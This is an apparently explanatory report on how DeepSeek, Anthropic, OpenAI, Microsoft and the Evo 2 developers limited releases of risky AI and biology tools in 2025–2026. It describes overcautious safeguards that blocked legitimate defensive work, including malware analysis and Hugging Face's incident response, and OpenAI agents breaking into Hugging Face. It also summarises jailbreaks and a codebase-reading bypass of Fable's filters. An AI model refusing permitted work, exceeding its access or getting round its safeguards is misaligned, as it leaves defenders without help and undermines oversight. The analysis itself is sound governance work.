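DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy and approve open-weight releases at L2 and L3. According to Liu, it has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, including a chair and two vice-chairs. It can invite outside experts as needed.

DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. This protects the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee that acts on the results includes both evaluators and release managers. If each of the seven groups on the committee filled one seat, the safety team would have one of the seven seats. That is still a stronger check than at Meta, where two officials approve releases. No outsider can stop a release at either company. Liu also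 doubts whether companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those conflict with commercial interests.

The red lines leave the committee a lot of freedom. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on a still-developing international discussion. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy contains no fixed numerical limits.

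Suppose five experts estimate Alder's remaining cyber risk at 30, 35, 40, 55 and 65 out of 100, and the red line is at 60. The average is 45, which leaves a margin of 15 points, but one expert thinks Alder has already crossed the line. The committee would have to decide whether to use the average or the highest estimate, and whether 15 points is enough. If it hadn't set a rule in advance, it could choose one after seeing which allowed the release.

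A numerical threshold would not necessarily be better than expert judgement, as Meta's lenient criterion for biology prompts shows. When nobody knows what score would make a weapon feasible, an honest expert may be a better guide than a precise figure. But expert judgement is only as convincing as the reasons given for it, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing those reasons in full.

For an L3 model, DeepSeek has to document the margin only internally. It says it will include the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing in each future model card, the document that describes a model on release. Readers will learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin, though perhaps not how large it was or who disagreed. OpenAI likewise did not publish its biology thresholds for gpt-oss. The secrecy matters more for L3 models because they have no equal among the models already available to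 download.

DeepSeek has reason to keep some of the analysis private, because a full account of how close a model comes to helping with a chemical attack, and which steps it still gets wrong, would be an information hazard. It could show the analysis in confidence to a government institute or an evaluator such as Concordia and publish the reviewer's conclusion, so that someone outside the company could check the margin without the details becoming public. ChinaTechNews expects that organisations covered by the EU's AI Act may have to test downloaded models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

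### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. It argues that they speed up academic research, encourage innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and benefit security teams and people who build safety tools. According to Zhao, DeepSeek says it aims to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping the benefits, and does not treat openness itself as the risk. It explains the timing by citing a growing body of research suggesting that advanced general-purpose models may be able to cause large-scale harm.

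DeepSeek has commercial reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. Free weights made the company popular. The MIT licence under which it published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 let businesses run the model on their own computers and let cloud companies offer it without asking DeepSeek. Inc. Russia suggests that keeping the best models closed would make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own service. Withholding an L3 model could therefore be both cautious and profitable, and without the red-line analysis outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more.

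Customers who need to keep data on their own machines could also switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. This limits how much DeepSeek can gain from closing its models, and how much it can improve safety if it is the only one to do so.

### From unpublished tests to a written policy

DeepSeek had earlier described itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach", but it had published little about whether its models were safe to release openly. Its open reasoning model was already competing with OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote about the safety promises of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

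That September, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for the most serious risks. DeepSeek had not announced the results, and the newspaper noted that Chinese companies generally did not announce such results.

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2 without reporting any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous and acknowledged that there were few known cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. It objected to the habit of releasing models without testing them, because some later model will be dangerous and the developer will find out too late. Its example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse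 material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. Given the earlier newspaper report, DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without saying so, which would have been safer than not testing but wouldn't have helped outsiders judge the release.

In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that a method of bypassing V3.2's refusals, already posted on social media, worked unchanged on the next generation, V4-Pro. People with little skill could reuse it for many harmful requests, and DeepSeek could not fix the copies they had downloaded.

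By the end of 2026, DeepSeek had paid for an outside evaluation, allowed the unflattering results to appear, and published rules for its next releases. This is a large change from V3.2, but it consists mostly of promises. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish an L2 or L3 model and its evaluators don't want it to.

### Other Chinese labs and official guidance

Alibaba and Tencent have changed their models instead of restricting who can download them. Actualno reports that both have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. How long the reduction lasts depends on whether the companies trained the models to refuse or removed the underlying skill, which ordinary programming also requires. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.3 in stages.

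These measures are recent exceptions. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, came with published safety test results. The companies may have tested the rest without publishing the results, and the figure counts weak models the same as powerful ones. Still, outsiders had almost no evidence for judging the safety of the great majority of these models.

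Chinese regulation gave companies little reason to publish more, since it mainly covered online services offered to the public in China. Companies treated the weights they posted on international platforms as research tools and a way to catch up with American competitors. In September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Actualno, it was the first version to warn officially that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

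Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in official thinking. The dates fit, and DeepSeek includes loss of control among its four risks. But the government may have been only one influence, because DeepSeek was already working with Concordia that autumn and draws on Concordia's framework for its red lines. DeepSeek has said it will revisit its levels if China regulates the publication of weights.

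## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: access limited to vetted users

DeepSeek's policy covers models it may release for download. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both unusually good at breaking into software. Both companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so in 2026 they had to decide which customers could use these hosted models, and with how many safeguards switched off.

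### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic believed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Its evidence was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of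 the machine.

Developers had already fixed these three. For many of the others, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic chose the participants itself, though it suggested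 that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws it could disclose. Its first update came after 45 days and gave mostly totals and examples, because describing unrepaired flaws would have endangered users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, so outsiders cannot check how it applied that standard.

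### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released the next version as two products, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went first to the members of Project Glasswing.

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Project Glasswing's members could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry filter. The cybersecurity filter would stay on for them, because work such as vaccine research doesn't require breaking into networks.

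Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, and the company can detect the pattern only if it still has the earlier requests.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its own "robust enough". It had some evidence for this, as outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a competition that pays people for finding faults) without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards weren't there. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.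 It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users, a safeguard Anthropic had disclosed only in the long safety document published with the release. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, objected that Anthropic should stop using its own best model for such work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible. This was an improvement because users who don't know that a weaker model has answered can't complain about a mistaken block or allow for the worse answer.

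### The government's order

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the US government before releasing it. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict a model.

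The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood someone had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that this had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

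The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, then lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. DW also reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

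The order exposed a weakness of hosted access for defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security industry, whose firms had lost the models overnight through no fault of their own.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI ties its release decisions to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it also used for gpt-oss. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage.

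OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, because it could do serious damage if someone stole it or it escaped from a test. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives some users more access than the public. Its trusted-access programme vets defenders who want to use its models for security work. Through Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, it plans to offer approved users less restrictive safeguards.

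### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI applied the Critical rules to Astra before any customers had access and before it was sure that the model had reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

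By then OpenAI had another reason to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had taken a week to find out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had not taken part but was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had. OpenAI paused training new models for two weeks, increased its monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that the incident and the early evidence about Astra together made this work more urgent.

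On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a limited group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users may be able to review a flagged action, but in the API the task stops.

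A Critical rating therefore delayed Astra by weeks and restricted part of it, but OpenAI still released the model to the public. Whether that was safe depends on the safeguards. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, says OpenAI raised Astra's refusal rate for harmful requests to 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can block an account that keeps trying, so the company depends heavily on monitoring as well as refusals.

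By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had much the same arrangement. On the day OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

### How the companies' release rules changed

Both companies had loosened their written rules before these releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports, which outsiders can criticise but which don't stop a release by themselves.

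OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower. In 2025 it replaced this rule with a judgement about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as it did so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

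These clauses have some of the weakness of DeepSeek's levels, because a less careful rival can give a company grounds to relax. They also make the policies a poor guide to what the companies will do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview only six weeks after weakening its pledge, and it cited the model's abilities and the lack of good safeguards rather than the policy. OpenAI cited its framework when it slowed Astra. That makes its decision easier to check against a rule, though the rule lets OpenAI judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

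### Who gets wider access

Anthropic has moved gradually from choosing partners to taking applications. Its Cyber Verification Program first relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for security professionals. Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to add Mythos-class models to the program, and did so on 6 October 2026. The rules in *Cyber Verification Program* now divide users into three tiers.

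| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
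| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional security testing | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier. All tiers include Mythos models, but users in higher tiers have fewer requests blocked. Every tier still forbids extortion, attacks that cause physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

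Security conditions become stricter too. A Red Team applicant must confirm that it checks its staff's backgrounds and controls their devices, because a criminal who steals an approved user's password gets that user's access. From 15 December, the Defense tier requires login methods that resist phishing.

Anthropic decides on applications, and reviews those for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government". It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

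The conditions for widening access to a model are much vaguer. Anthropic said it needed far stronger safeguards before it could offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but it did not publish a test for them in advance. It later released Fable based on its own assessment, supported by outside testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still offers its latest Mythos model only to vetted organisations, and the public gets the same model as Fable 5.2.

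### How much time defenders gained

The main argument for limiting access to Mythos was that defenders could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic's results for open-source software suggest that finding flaws was easier than repairing them. The May figures for reports and repairs come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, as updated by Anthropic (2026).

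| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix almost tripled. These figures make the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some of the November reports were only days old and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them describe flaws that don't exist.

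Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws by November and confirmed 94% of them. Checking flaws takes time, and so does repairing them, which maintainers of open-source software often do as volunteers. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

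Anthropic normally follows the custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. With thousands of reports waiting, maintainers may not be able to keep to a timetable designed for people who find flaws one at a time. Anthropic handled Mythos's cryptographic results differently, telling experts and the government first.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck questioned the figures about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Someone else had repaired at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still considers AI very useful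 for finding flaws. His evidence mainly shows that the large early totals were a poor measure of how much safer anyone had become.

Companies that could repair their own software did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Some progress didn't depend on the restricted model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning service Claude Security used the generally available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

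The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, which would mean ones comparable to Mythos Preview appear between August and November 2026. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months. By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but it endangers anyone who installs updates late.

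Defenders therefore probably gained some months, and large software companies were best placed to use them. The extra time was too short for much of the open-source software that Anthropic scanned.

Anthropic mentioned no unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in its May and June updates. If any occurred, the company could close the accounts involved, a remedy Meta did not have after the LLaMA leak.

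### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

When a company limits access to a useful defensive tool, it also chooses which defenders get the advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made this criticism in June, noting that security firms once competed on talent, data and infrastructure but now also compete on access to models. Project Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic had a good reason to start with them, since fixing Windows or Chrome protects a huge number of people, but small organisations also run old software and have fewer people to maintain it.

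The safeguards can also block people who are plainly doing defensive work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to help the newsletter's writer explain malware that searched for Claude Code's own files. The tool referred the writer to the Cyber Verification Program.

Hugging Face had the same problem in a real emergency. Anthropic's safeguards blocked its investigation of the July break-in, so it turned to open-weight models. An investigator has to read the attacker's code, reconstruct what it did and sometimes run it again, so the requests look much like an attacker's. Anthropic said in June that Fable's filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for a security team, which may spend the whole day on the subjects that trigger them.

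Vetting is also too slow for emergencies. Even a quick two-day check is too long for a company under attack, so organisations have to apply in advance, and many won't know that they need to. An open-weight model is available immediately and can run on the victim's own machines, so stolen passwords and customer records don't have to be sent to another company. Attackers can download open-weight models too, but withholding the closed model from Hugging Face didn't prevent that.

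Neither company denies that its safeguards block legitimate work. In a later post on Fable's biology filter, Anthropic said it had accepted too many false alarms because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules, with advice from outside experts, to let more harmless questions through.

The October changes to the Cyber Verification Program address part of the criticism. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, which explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, with an ordinary paid subscription. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos's original price. But approved users may still be blocked at times, and individuals cannot get Red Team Access regardless of skill. A small testing firm without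 recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

Security companies can also apply to build defensive products on Claude Mythos, but Anthropic accepts applications only if the products' customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. This restriction has a safety reason, since a vetted company could otherwise pass its access on to unvetted customers. But Anthropic's own Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic controls access for firms that may compete with it.

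## Microsoft's protein-design study and Evo 2: withholding part of a biological result

Two biology projects published most of their work and withheld one part. Microsoft's researchers published a paper about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, but placed the most sensitive data and code with an outside body that vets people who request them. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers left certain viruses out of the training data, then let anyone download the model.

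### What Microsoft's researchers tested

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and a few, such as ricin, are poisons. Each protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines its shape and therefore what it does. A scientist who wants to make a new protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. Many companies that make DNA check the customer and screen the order, mainly by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones.

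AI design tools can propose a protein with a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence. This is valuable for medicine, but it could weaken screening that relies on sequence similarity. In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, tested this while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used openly available tools to design thousands of variants of ricin on a computer, and asked DNA companies whether their software would flag them. In Microsoft's *Ideas* (2025), a podcast with four of the study's authors, Horvitz said two major companies had failed to detect the variants.

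The team then expanded its list to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, because a repair that worked for ricin might not work for other proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, about 1,000 for each protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

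Nobody made any of these proteins. The researchers used software to predict each variant's shape, then ranked the variants by how reliable the prediction seemed and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to work like the original, so they were the most important for screening to catch.

Before the repair, detection in this group varied by tool, and in some cases the software flagged almost nothing. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a later review, reports that the software caught 97% after the repair. It still missed 3%, so the repair reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

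The larger uncertainty comes from doing the whole study on computers. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) points out that no one knows how many of the variants would be toxic. If most would be harmless, the original weakness was less serious than it looked. The ranking could also place a working toxin among the variants that worried the researchers least. The 97% is therefore good evidence that the software now recognises what the researchers considered suspicious, but weaker evidence about real danger. Laboratory tests would have reduced this uncertainty, but they would have required making new toxins.

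The repair has held up reasonably well so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* describes a follow-up study that gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two passed without further changes, and the other two improved after being upgraded.

James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, would like someone to repeat the original study every six months. Its design tools were two years old by the time it was published. Proteins that resemble nothing in nature will be even harder to screen, because screeners would have to predict what they do from the sequence alone. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called this a significant challenge for the future.

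### Repair first, publication later

Horvitz's team followed the computer-security custom of coordinated disclosure.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the ricin test | A few DNA companies, workshop participants and US officials |
| The following weeks | Screening providers repaired their software for ricin | The same small group |
| Until mid-2024 | The team tested more proteins and improved the repairs | Partners who had agreed to confidentiality |
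| Around July 2024 | The team explained the weakness and the repair to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | DNA companies in about ten countries |
| December 2024 | The team posted a preprint that left out many details | The public |
| October 2025 | Science published the paper | The public, with some data and code reserved for approved researchers |

The officials' reaction helped settle the first step. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute the write-up. Another official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer-security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

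Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this custom suits biology, but the weakness here was in software. Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, which made a short period of secrecy useful. Anthropic and OpenAI had no quick fix for their later findings in cryptography.

The patches help only with orders that are screened by updated software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes them as "adopted globally", which does not necessarily mean that every supplier uses them. In 2024 the US government drew up rules to direct federal research money to DNA companies that screen their orders, and it was rewriting those rules when the paper came out.

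Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what it could include. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were so severe that the team should share nothing.

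Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since he wanted to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The peer reviewers also asked for some of the sensitive details. The team eventually arranged to share these with other scientists, without publishing them, through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology.

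### How the IBBIS tiers work

The authors first asked what each item would let a malicious person do that open-source tools did not already allow. This marginal-risk test led them to publish more. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said the Science paper restored much of what the preprint had left out.

The Microsoft team divided the restricted material into three tiers by how much work it would save someone who wanted to do harm. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening software flagged, and the third contains the code. The restrictions mainly deny people a shortcut, since the team built its system from tools available to anyone.

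Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Alexanian said the people who designed the process focused on what should disqualify someone, because they wanted most people with a reason to see the data to get it. Applicants should belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for why they don't. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

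As with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though, objections go back to the organisation that made the decision.

Microsoft paid for the arrangement with an endowment meant to cover storage, distribution and review indefinitely. It took the idea from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which has a similar fund. An endowment gives the donor less influence than a grant that has to be renewed each year, and Microsoft does not choose who may check its work. However, IBBIS is not completely independent of the study, because Alexanian is also an author of the paper.

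The rules allow material to become public once the risk has fallen, and allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft does not explain what evidence would show that the risk had fallen. Two sensible tests would be whether equivalent data had appeared elsewhere and whether companies had adopted screening methods that the old data would not help anyone evade.

Microsoft published its account four days after the paper, too early to include figures on how many people had applied. The number of refusals and the time applicants wait will matter more than the written rules. If independent researchers are rarely approved, or decisions take months, the system will be much less open than Alexanian intended.

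### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 learned to predict DNA sequences from a large collection of genomes, much as a language model learns to predict text. Its developers released it openly, but they left out training data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. This omission was supposed to limit what the model itself could do, so they did not need to vet the people who downloaded it. OpenAI used the same approach when it filtered biological material from gpt-oss's training data.

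As released, Evo 2 seems poor at writing viral genes. In *ViroBench* (2026), a comparison of genome models on tasks involving viruses, the largest version of Evo 2 succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts even with short genes. This fits the developers' aim but does not prove that the exclusion caused the weakness, since other genome models in the comparison did no better.

Outside researchers have since found that the exclusion is easy to reverse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a smaller version of Evo 2 further on viral data. After a modest amount of this training, the model predicted sequences from the excluded kinds of virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. The researchers concluded that filtering did not resist tampering in this setting.

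*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that work with proteins instead of whole genomes. After further training, filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones on tests involving viruses that infect humans. This happened at every size the researchers tested, though the larger models needed more training.

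*Deep Ignorance* found filtering more durable in language models. One possible reason is that viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, so a genome model trained only on other genomes has already learned much of what it needs to model viruses. A language model trained without text about a specialised laboratory method may have more to learn.

Predicting a virus's sequence also falls far short of designing a virus that works. The studies show that the exclusion is easy to get around, but not that getting around it gives someone a useful weapon. The exclusion still prevents people who don't know how to train models from using the downloaded model in this way, and it needs no upkeep.

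Scientists who study viruses have good reasons to restore the missing ability, and they would retrain the model in the same way as an attacker. A harmless research group could therefore remove the protection for everyone by publishing its retrained copy.

### Comparing the two methods

Other scientists can check Evo 2 much more easily than the Microsoft study. Anyone can download the model, repeat the developers' tests and try to undo the exclusion, which is how the exclusion's weakness became known. Readers of the Microsoft paper can follow the argument and see the overall results, but they have to apply to IBBIS to repeat the work in full, and confidentiality terms may limit what they can publish. This arrangement is still far better for science than the vague version that the journal rejected, and it is probably good enough for a study meant mainly to get a specific weakness repaired.

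IBBIS's method costs more to run because IBBIS has to review applications for as long as the material remains restricted, while Evo 2's developers had nothing to administer after deciding what to do with their data. Few university groups could provide an endowment. Wittmann hopes other teams can avoid the long delay by copying the arrangement, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar tiers with other researchers. Each project would pay less if several shared one committee.

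The exclusion in Evo 2 applies equally to legitimate scientists and would-be attackers. IBBIS can distinguish between them, but it relies partly on institutional affiliation, which makes access harder for independent scientists and perhaps for those at universities the committee doesn't know. IBBIS is willing to consider an explanation, which helps if the committee accepts such explanations in practice.

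IBBIS's restrictions are probably more durable than Evo 2's data exclusion, because the committee can keep the number of copies small and refuse suspicious applicants. Approved users could still leak their copies, as someone did with LLaMA. The viral data that Evo 2's developers excluded are largely available from public databases, so anyone can add them back.

### Proposals to grade biological data

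The researchers behind *ViroBench* also trained a small model on a collection rich in viruses, and found that well-chosen data could partly make up for the model's size. If data matter that much, a rule that covers only one developer's model will not achieve much. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on the data themselves in a statement after the 50th-anniversary Asilomar conference in 2025. (The original conference, in 1975, discussed the safety of genetic engineering.)

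*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two proposals that followed. The first would sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data would probably contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. Each level would have its own technical restrictions, and most biological data would stay open.

The second proposal concerns the models. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend stricter access controls for riskier tools, balanced against researchers' need for equitable access. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Managed access would prevent users from removing safeguards, but a developer would have to host the model instead of posting its files. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* raises the concern that academic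 laboratories would struggle with the cost.

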